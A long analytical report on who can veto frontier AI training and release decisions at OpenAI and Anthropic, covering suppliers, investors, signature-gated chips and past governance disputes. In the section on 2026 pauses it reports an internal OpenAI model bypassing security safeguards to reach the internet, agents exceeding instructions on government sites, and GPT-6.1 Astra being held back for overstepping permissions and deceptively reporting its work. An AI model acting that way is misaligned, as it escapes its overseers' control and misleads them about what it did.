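Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 quietly on Bing users in India in 2022, against OpenAI's advice and without this board's clearance. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* attributes this finding to a New Yorker investigation from April 2026. If the report is right, any veto the board had was nominal, because Microsoft had its own copy of the model and its own search engine and could ignore the board.

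In this episode, the supplier deployed a model that the developer wanted to hold back, the opposite of the check that suppliers are usually thought to provide. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032. In veto player theory, the licence is an added alternative, which can make a release easier but never harder. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt releases by the company and by affiliates that the Foundation controls, but Microsoft isn't such an affiliate. The terms of the licence would determine whether Microsoft could offer a model that the committee had refused.

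#### What the new agreements left

OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their agreement in October 2025. OpenAI promised to buy a further $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, according to Microsoft (2025). In return, OpenAI no longer had to offer Microsoft the first chance to supply its computing power. That right had affected where OpenAI could run its models, but not which models it could build.

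Microsoft kept more power over sales. According to Lockwood's summary of the terms, any product OpenAI sold through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software use a model, had to run on Azure unless the customer was a US national security agency. If Microsoft had refused to host a model, OpenAI might have been unable to sell most customers API access to it. Microsoft may therefore have had something close to a veto over this way of deploying a model, though OpenAI could still have put the model in ChatGPT.

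Another term concerned the publication of weights. OpenAI announced that it was "now able to release open weight models that meet requisite capability criteria", which implies that it had not been free to do so before. If OpenAI still needs Microsoft's consent to release a model that fails the criteria, Microsoft is a veto player over the least reversible kind of release. It is unclear from the wording who decides whether a model meets the criteria.

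The agreement also required an independent panel to verify any claim that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence, because a verified claim would change the companies' rights and payments. The panel could block the claim, but OpenAI didn't need the panel's consent to train or release the model.

In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft loosened their agreement again. OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud provider, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the clause on artificial general intelligence is gone. Microsoft says new products will still come to Azure first, "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Its announcement lists no right for Microsoft to approve a model.

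Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights after OpenAI agreed to a $50 billion deal with Amazon that may have breached them. Microsoft considered suing, according to The Standard's *Microsoft, OpenAI change terms of deal so startup can court Amazon*, but Directions on Microsoft (2026) says it never did. Instead, it secured a 20% share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030, up to a cap, regardless of what OpenAI's technology achieves by then. This fits well with Munger's comparison of a veto to property, since Microsoft traded a power to block for a more certain income.

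Microsoft still has bargaining power as a major shareholder in OpenAI and its main cloud supplier, but OpenAI can also turn to Amazon, Google and Oracle. Microsoft earns more when OpenAI sells more, but it is also building its own frontier models, as Sweezy (2026) reported in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*. If Microsoft tried to delay an OpenAI model, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the reason was safety or competition.

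### Anthropic's suppliers

Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic, according to Clubic's *Google et Amazon vont détenir près d'un tiers d'Anthropic*. At the offer price of $83, Amazon's shares were worth about $159 billion and Google's about $149 billion. But these are Class N shares, which carry no vote unless the law requires one. NDTV Profit reported that Amazon also has no board seat and no right to send an observer.

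Delaware law gives a class of shareholders a vote on charter changes that would damage the rights of that class. Amazon holds 34% of the Class N shares and Google 32%, so together they could probably block such a change, although neither could do it alone. This veto would cover the terms of their own shares, not decisions about a model. Keeping the shares would not give them a general vote, because Class N shares generally become voting shares only when the holder transfers them to an unaffiliated buyer.

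#### The computing contracts

In September 2026, Reuters saw a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus, in which the company planned to spend at least $518 billion on computing over a decade. The table lists the largest items, as reported in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | How firm the contract is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion in equipment leases | Not stated | Largely non-cancellable by either side, except after a default |
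| Google | At least $111.1 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays even for capacity it doesn't use |
| Amazon | $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic pays even for capacity it doesn't use |
| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion | Through 2029 | Largely cancellable with 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Non-cancellable unless Microsoft commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it |

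Anthropic removed the total from the public version of the prospectus. MarketWatch later estimated it at up to $807 billion. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), this estimate mixes firm commitments with spending that may never happen, so it isn't comparable with the earlier figure.

Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft cost about $31 billion a year, averaged over their terms, whether or not it uses the computers. This makes a pause more expensive, which makes it harder for anyone inside Anthropic to stop a training run. The effect is smaller because Anthropic has more customer demand than it can serve and could use the idle chips to meet it.

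CNA's account doesn't cover what rights the suppliers have to suspend service, but Anthropic warned investors that suppliers might reduce its computing power, charge more for it or stop providing it. A supplier that cut Anthropic off without good grounds would risk a lawsuit and the loss of a customer worth tens of billions of dollars.

Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI, is the supplier best placed to end its contract. Anthropic pays it $1.25 billion a month for a data centre in Memphis, and either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to Your AI Reference (2026), a minor website relaying a CNBC report on SpaceX's prospectus. Anthropic's total computing bill averaged about $1.5 billion a month in the first half of 2026. Musk, whose company develops the rival Grok models, could therefore remove a large part of Anthropic's computing power without alleging a breach.

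Even so, he couldn't choose which model Anthropic lost. Anthropic treats its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, and can use chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. If SpaceX objected to one model and withdrew, Anthropic could move that model to another supplier's chips and cut back on something else. It would struggle to replace all the lost capacity quickly, so SpaceX might still win concessions by threatening to withdraw. But Anthropic could finish many releases within the 90 days.

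#### Sales and money

The cloud companies also sell Anthropic's models. Clubic puts sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft at about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first three quarters of 2026. Any of them could presumably decline to offer a particular model, subject to its contract. Losing all three would hurt Anthropic badly, but it could still release the model through its own website and API.

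Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) adds that these companies can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, and that this could influence how they allocate computing power. A supplier that competes with its customer has a reason to use its leverage, but that reason is as likely to be commercial as protective.

Investors can attach conditions to their money. In April 2026, Google promised Anthropic up to $40 billion, of which $30 billion depends on milestones, according to Nolan (2026). Amazon agreed to provide up to $15 billion in $5 billion instalments as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity. It can refuse an instalment if Anthropic misses a target, but such targets reward faster growth, so they are a poor check on a reckless training run. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, before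 its record stock listing, so it could do without any single investor for a while.

Suppliers are even less of a check on Google's own models. Google designs its own AI chips and runs them in its own data centres, so the company that would have to refuse service to Gemini is Google itself. The companies that manufacture the chips could withhold next year's supply, but they have no control over chips Google has already installed.

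On the published terms, suppliers add no veto players to this report's counts for an ordinary public release at OpenAI or Anthropic, with the possible exception of Microsoft's consent to some open-weight releases at OpenAI. A supplier would also be unlikely to stop a chief executive from secretly retraining a model to serve himself, because the training run could be small and cloud companies don't ordinarily inspect what each customer trains on their computers.

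A supplier without the power to block a decision can still alert someone who has it. Amazon reportedly gave the warning that led the US government to restrict Anthropic's models in June 2026, although its shares in Anthropic carried no votes.

### Chips that need several signatures

A chip could in principle enforce a veto by not running unless particular people have approved. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", describe how states might use such chips to control frontier AI. The system is still a design and has not been deployed.

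Each AI chip would have a second processor beside it, inside a tamper-resistant casing. This guarantee processor would check the chip's activity against a set of rules. For example, it could block the training of a very large model that hadn't passed certain safety tests. It would accept new rules only if they carried the digital signatures of the approvers, who would mostly be major states or groups of states. The rules would expire after, say, three months, and a chip without a valid set would lock down.

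In a simpler version, the chip runs only if it has an operating licence, which also uses digital signatures. A more precise version would let approvers veto individual training runs that advance the frontier of AI, but Aarne and Petrie expect it to be harder to build.

In a "k of n" arrangement, k of the n approvers must sign, so n − k + 1 refusals block a decision. Each approver is a veto player if k equals n; otherwise, the approvers together count as one. Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring only one signature for a chip's operating licence, so that the chip stops only if every approver refuses. This would keep a single government from disabling other people's chips.

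Suppose, using invented numbers, that five approvers vote independently on training runs. Each has a 90% chance of approving a safe run, because approvers sometimes refuse for selfish reasons. Each also has a 30% chance of approving a dangerous run, by mistake or for gain.

| Signatures needed | Safe runs that go ahead | Dangerous runs that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 99% | 16% |
| 4 of 5 | 92% | 3% |
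| 5 of 5 | 59% | 0.2% |

Requiring all five signatures stops nearly every dangerous run, but also two-fifths of the safe ones. Requiring four of the five looks like a good compromise here, though the result depends on the approvers deciding independently. If three of them always follow the same ally, that ally controls the decision under a three-of-five rule.

Collusion of this kind is Aarne and Petrie's main worry about letting a majority of the approvers decide. A majority could pass rules that slow down the chips or models that one rival state relies on, perhaps to force it to share its technology. Major states would therefore probably insist on a veto. But a state that didn't know whether it would end up ahead or behind might accept majority rule, because it would let the others restrain whoever came to dominate AI.

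If every approver must agree to a new restriction, the one least worried about the risk decides, because its refusal leaves the old rules in place. The most worried approver decides if all must agree before chips can keep running. Any approver could then also extort concessions by threatening to let everyone's chips lock down. The threat would be worse from a state that had secretly found a way to free its own chips.

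Aarne and Petrie's basic design requires every approver to sign new rules but lets a smaller share, such as a majority, extend existing ones. With only three approvers, two could still demand concessions from the third by refusing an extension. If one signature were enough for an extension, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones in its own data centres.

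They also consider leaving the veto over continued operation in place, on the grounds that AI development affects everyone and should require the consent of all the major parties. The veto would be easier to accept if it covered only chips used for research, so that a dispute didn't shut down AI systems that hospitals or power grids were using.

Aarne and Petrie would like every chip to permit some basic level of computing, whatever the approvers decide, to protect ordinary users from censorship. A chief executive who needed only a few chips to retrain an existing model might fit within that allowance. He could also use older chips, which lack the guarantee processor and would make up almost all of the world's supply when the scheme began.

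## What happened when someone tried to block a decision

Without chips that enforce a refusal, people who objected to a decision have had to rely on charters, contracts and whatever pressure they could apply.

### OpenAI's board and Sam Altman

In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, and outside investors held stakes in a for-profit subsidiary. The nonprofit's directors had no duty to increase those investors' profits. According to Time, Altman had helped design this arrangement so that OpenAI could build powerful AI without the usual market incentives.

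In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying it had lost confidence in him. Fried and Reiter say safety was apparently part of the reason. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the episode for OpenAI, concluded in 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of that review, so outsiders can't easily judge between the two accounts.

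OpenAI was worth more than $80 billion at the time, and the dismissal put most of that at risk. Microsoft and the venture capital investors pressed for Altman's return. So did the staff, many of whom held valuable equity. Fried and Reiter report that 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Five days after the dismissal, Altman was chief executive again, and two of the directors who had voted against him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were leaving the board.

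Once the board had dismissed Altman, the status quo was an OpenAI without him, and he could return only if the directors agreed. Nobody lawfully overruled them. They gave up their veto because the staff had changed what would happen if they used it. At first, refusing to take Altman back meant that OpenAI would carry on under somebody else. After the staff's threat, it meant that he and nine-tenths of the company might soon be working at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority. A director who thought Altman unfit to run OpenAI could still prefer his return to losing most of the company to Microsoft.

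Slapin's argument about the European Union, that a veto is worth little when the other side can leave, fits these five days well. Nobody had the formal power to override the veto, but several hundred employees and a rich company ready to hire them did so in practice. It is doubtful that either could have succeeded alone.

The directors dismissed Altman rather than vetoing the release of a model. Dismissal was a broader power because it changed who would make every later decision, and so it gave everyone who depended on him a reason to fight. Refusing a single release would have left him in his job and the company in business. The staff might have accepted that more calmly, but this is a guess because the board didn't try it.

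The objectors ended up with less influence. OpenAI began assembling a new board with more conventional business experience. In May 2024 two leaders of its safety work resigned, and one, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fried and Reiter add that Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever, whom they count among the most safety-minded researchers, eventually left to start competing companies. They conclude that the board may well have made OpenAI less safe. That is plausible, but these people left at least six months after the dismissal and may have had other reasons.

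In an Economist article that Time quotes, Toner and McCauley concluded from their experience that self-regulation would be unenforceable under the pressure of immense profits, and that governments had to take an active part.

Anthropic's investors and customers spent that weekend asking whether the same thing could happen there. Brian Israel, the company's general counsel, told them it could not, partly because the directors whom Anthropic's trust elects also owe duties to the shareholders and so probably could not do anything so drastic. Those duties protect investors, but they also make the trust less likely to stop a dangerous model against the shareholders' wishes.

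### Ben & Jerry's and the Israeli licence

Fried and Reiter know of only one earlier company, Ben & Jerry's, where the guardians of a mission chose their own successors and could override the investors. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to a group of independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's integrity and "social mission". For about twenty years the two sides settled their disputes in private.

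In July 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that made and sold its ice cream in Israel. Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026) describes their aim as ending sales in Israeli-controlled territories. The licence would expire unless somebody renewed it, so the default favoured the directors.

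The announcement led to boycotts of the company, and several American states sold their investments in Unilever. An activist investor intervened, and the directors and Unilever fought each other in court. Unilever's chief executive resigned, and its market value fell by billions of dollars, which was far more than Ben & Jerry's had ever been worth. (A company of Unilever's size can lose billions for many reasons, so the directors may not be to blame for the whole fall.)

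In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories permanently. The directors' refusal had lasted about a year and left them further from their goal, because under the old licence they could have waited for the next renewal, and now there would never be one. In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream businesses, so these directors can't impose costs on it again.

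The directors' power failed the test of whether it could resist being bypassed. They could refuse to renew a licence, but Unilever gave the same company the same rights another way.

### Can a guardian do too much?

The usual complaint about such guardians is that they will do too little, because they gain nothing personally from pursuing the mission, while founders, investors and employees with shares push them towards profit. Fried and Reiter accept this, but argue that guardians may also do too much and can be "worse than useless", because they answer to nobody who would be harmed by a mistake. Guardians at both OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's endangered or harmed the investors and, according to Fried and Reiter, achieved the opposite of what they wanted.

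They prefer Anthropic's design because of its kill switch. They expect the threat of dismissal to make the trustees careful, and they expect any future company that appoints guardians to copy the arrangement.

The best reply is that the directors in these same two cases had too little power. Both groups lost because other people could get around them. If Unilever had been unable to grant permanent rights, the licence would have lapsed as the directors intended. Altman might well have stayed dismissed if OpenAI's staff had had nowhere else to go. On this reading, a mechanism for removing the directors would only have made them lose sooner. Governance Intelligence reports that Fried and Reiter themselves acknowledge that trustees whom investors can remove may be less effective on safety.

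Fried and Reiter could answer that no charter can make 700 people stay in their jobs, so a guardian's real power will always be smaller than its power on paper, and directors who forget this can wreck what they were supposed to protect. That seems right as advice to directors, but it is a weaker argument for letting investors dismiss them. Investors could be quick to remove a guardian who was right, because they bear much of the cost of an unnecessary delay but only a small part of the harm from a dangerous model. Most of that harm would fall on people who own no shares.

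Neither company tried a middle option, in which a committee can hold back one model until the company fixes a specific fault. The chief executive would stay in office and older products would stay on sale. Investors would have to accept a delay, whereas the directors in 2023 asked them to risk the company. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee now has roughly this power, but there is no public evidence of how staff and investors would react if it held back a model they badly wanted to launch.

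Two cases can't settle much, and selling ice cream is not a close parallel to training a frontier model. But the cases do give a reason to ask, about any veto, what the other side would do next if it were refused.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

No board fought its chief executive in public over the decisions of 2026. The companies announced them as their own.

OpenAI's first pause followed the Hugging Face attack in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company immediately stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then let the work resume piece by piece. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities in its coming Astra model,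 and that it paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security rules.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Some smaller experiments had to wait longer.

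OpenAI wrote "we" throughout both posts and did not mention a board vote or a refusal by the Safety and Security Committee. Altman defended the August decision himself on X. Since the company's framework leaves such decisions to the chief executive, managers most likely decided both to stop and to start again. The committee may have pressed them in private, but nothing public shows that it used a power to block.

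Anthropic also assessed its own models that month but reached a different conclusion. It said no pause would be necessary as long as people followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

One of OpenAI's new arrangements comes closer to a check on the people running a project. Automated monitors now watch training and testing in which capable models use tools. If they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. Unless those teams can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they "are expected to pause the activity", so doubt is enough to halt the work. The monitoring takes substantial computing power, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20% of that used by the activity it monitors. But the post does not explain who must agree before the work restarts,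 or whether a senior manager could overrule the teams, so it isn't possible to tell whether the teams hold a veto or only carry out an instruction.

In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. This was its second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. An internal model had bypassed security safeguards to reach the internet without permission, Business Standard reports, and OpenAI had disclosed that agents had gone beyond their instructions, in some cases on government websites. Training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", a condition that OpenAI set and would judge itself. No end date for the pause appears to be public.

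NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI, in its essay of 30 November, cited the "real competitive cost" of the September pause and complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals kept to comparable standards. A leader who accepts such a disadvantage shows real restraint. But the public record doesn't identify anyone whose agreement he would need to end a pause if he later found the disadvantage too great.

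### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the company had planned to release it in October. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the company's own researchers had raised the concerns behind the decision. Of all the 2026 cases, this one comes closest to an objection blocking a decision.

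Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits of its task and permissions, or for telling users honestly what work it had done. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within bounds and stopping it from giving up too easily when it meets an obstacle. The new model persisted better than earlier ones. Ray adds that it had shown what OpenAI regarded as high levels of deception.

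Neither Jain's statement nor the news reports identify who made the decision. At least three accounts fit the facts. Altman may have read the researchers' findings and agreed with them, in which case they only gave advice and a veto played no part. The managers may have withdrawn the model because they expected the Safety and Security Committee to refuse it, in which case the committee's veto affected the outcome without being used. Or the committee may have used its veto and refused the model.

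Holding back the update was also easier for OpenAI than it would have been for a company with nothing else to sell. OpenAI had begun rolling out GPT-6 Astra at the start of September, so it could keep selling that model while it worked on the next. The decision is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if researchers objected to a model on which the company's revenue depended.

### Anthropic's six weeks

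On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that its purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called six weeks "substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The evaluator METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, Anthropic now makes about as much of this progress in six weeks as it then made in twelve.

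Anthropic also began an experiment in which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research meant to make future models more capable. This briefly restricts internal use, which few other checks cover.

News reports of the essay describe both measures as the company's own choice, announced by its chief executive, and do not mention a board vote or any role for the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January, so the company would again be judging itself.

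The company had taken a different view in February, when it dropped its pledge to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said then that stopping training while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Fortune, 2026). Nine months later Anthropic chose to slow down alone, but a six-week delay is much shorter than an open-ended pause, so the two positions can be consistent. Still, no outsider had to agree to either decision, as the theory predicts for a company with one veto player.

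Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though one day's trading can't show what investors thought of the delay in particular.

### Restraint or a second veto?

In the earlier release example, the chief executive wanted to go to 10 and the safety committee would accept nothing above 6. Suppose an incident frightens him and his ideal falls to 4. He now proposes 4, as he would have without the committee. Anyone who saw only the smaller release might credit the committee with it. But if he later wanted to go to 10 again, the committee would limit him to 6.

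Asking what would happen if the leader changed his mind distinguishes his restraint from a second veto. By that test, the public evidence from 2026 shows no additional veto player at either company. The table compares the cases.

| Case | Who objected, and with what power | What they or the company decided | How long it lasted | Who reversed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2023 | The board, which could dismiss the chief executive | To dismiss Altman | Five days | The board, under pressure from staff and investors |
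| Ben & Jerry's, July 2021 | Independent directors with power to override Unilever | To let the Israeli licence lapse | About a year | Unilever |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | No named objector outside management | To pause some training | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | No named objector outside management | To pause training and evaluation of its most capable models | Not public | Not public |
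| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Researchers, who as far as is known could only advise | To hold back the model | Not public | No reversal known |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | No named objector outside management | To delay a training run | At least six weeks planned | Anthropic can start or extend |

In the only two rows that involve a clear power to block a decision or dismiss a person, the attempt to use it failed. These two cases don't show that such powers always fail, because the cases that reach the public may not be typical.

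### Reading a veto that nobody has used

Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025 whether the committee had ever halted a release or made the company change one, because its proceedings are confidential. He said the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*. A request is weaker than a right of approval, though he may have been speaking loosely.

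His silence is hard to interpret, as are the votes of the European governments König and Junge studied, which hardly ever voted no. The committee may have no real power, or managers may change their plans in advance to suit it. In the release example, its record would show only approvals either way, but the release would be at 6 if the committee has power and at 10 if it has none.

A record without refusals is weak evidence about whether a committee has power, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a committee has considered ten releases and refused none. If it is powerless, that result is certain. If it is powerful but managers misjudge what it will accept one time in twenty, the chance of ten approvals is still about 60%. Someone who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely should now put the chance that the committee is powerless at about 63%, a small change.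 The record is strong evidence only against a third possibility, that the committee refuses a quarter of the releases it sees, because such a committee would approve ten in a row about 6% of the time.

Drafts would separate the two much better. Suppose that a powerful committee leads managers to tighten half of their proposals before the vote, while managers facing a powerless one would make similar changes to one in ten for their own reasons. If the files show that they tightened five of the ten, this is about 165 times as likely with the powerful committee as with the powerless one. The useful records would include:

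- each version of a release plan, with its date, from before the committee saw it to the final vote
- the reasons managers gave at the time for each change, and whether they mentioned the committee
- plans that managers dropped before anyone put them to the committee
- disagreements between the committee and management, and what each side did next.

The third kind is the easiest to miss, because a plan that nobody submits doesn't appear in the committee's minutes. An effective veto may also have most of its effect by keeping plans from being submitted.

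Managers who expected outsiders to read such files could stage them. They might first propose a much riskier release than they wanted, then pretend to back down to the one they had planned all along, which would make the committee look powerful. Records made for ordinary work, such as engineers' launch schedules, would be harder to stage than a memo to the board.

Comparisons can also help show a committee's influence. If the committee covers public releases but not internal use, the company should be more cautious about public releases, although companies also have commercial reasons to be careful with the public. Another useful comparison is before and after a change in the committee's membership. The OpenAI Foundation has appointed Paul Christiano, a safety researcher and former trustee of Anthropic's trust, to its board and to Kolter's committee. If managers' first drafts became stricter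 soon after he joined, before the committee had refused anything, that would suggest they were anticipating its views. It wouldn't prove it, because a company that was already becoming more cautious might also be more willing to accept a strict overseer.

An evaluator working inside a company could read the drafts and release only totals, so the company would not have to publish its secrets. The totals could include how many plans managers changed because they expected an objection.

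### Which disputes become public

Ben & Jerry's directors argued with Unilever in private for about two decades, and outsiders know little about who won those arguments, though they know a great deal about the one dispute that ended in court. If the directors got their way many times before 2021, their power would look much greater judged on all the disputes than on that one disaster.

The distortion can be large. For example, guardians and managers might have 100 disputes, 90 of which stay private. The guardians win half of the private disputes but only one of the ten public ones, because people tend to go public when they can't reach a compromise. The guardians therefore win 46% of all disputes, but someone relying on newspaper reports would put the figure at 10%.

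Private defeats are just as hidden, though, so the true rate could also be lower than the public one. A safety committee that gave way in every argument would have no reason to say so, and its members might be bound by confidentiality anyway.

OpenAI and Anthropic chose to announce most of the decisions of 2026 themselves, so the public is relying on the companies' own accounts of their restraint. Both have reasons to look responsible, and by August both were preparing to sell shares to the public. Companies don't announce pauses that a researcher proposed and a manager refused. The 2026 cases also come only from these two companies, so they don't show whether anyone at Meta, Alphabet or SpaceX tried to stop a model and failed.
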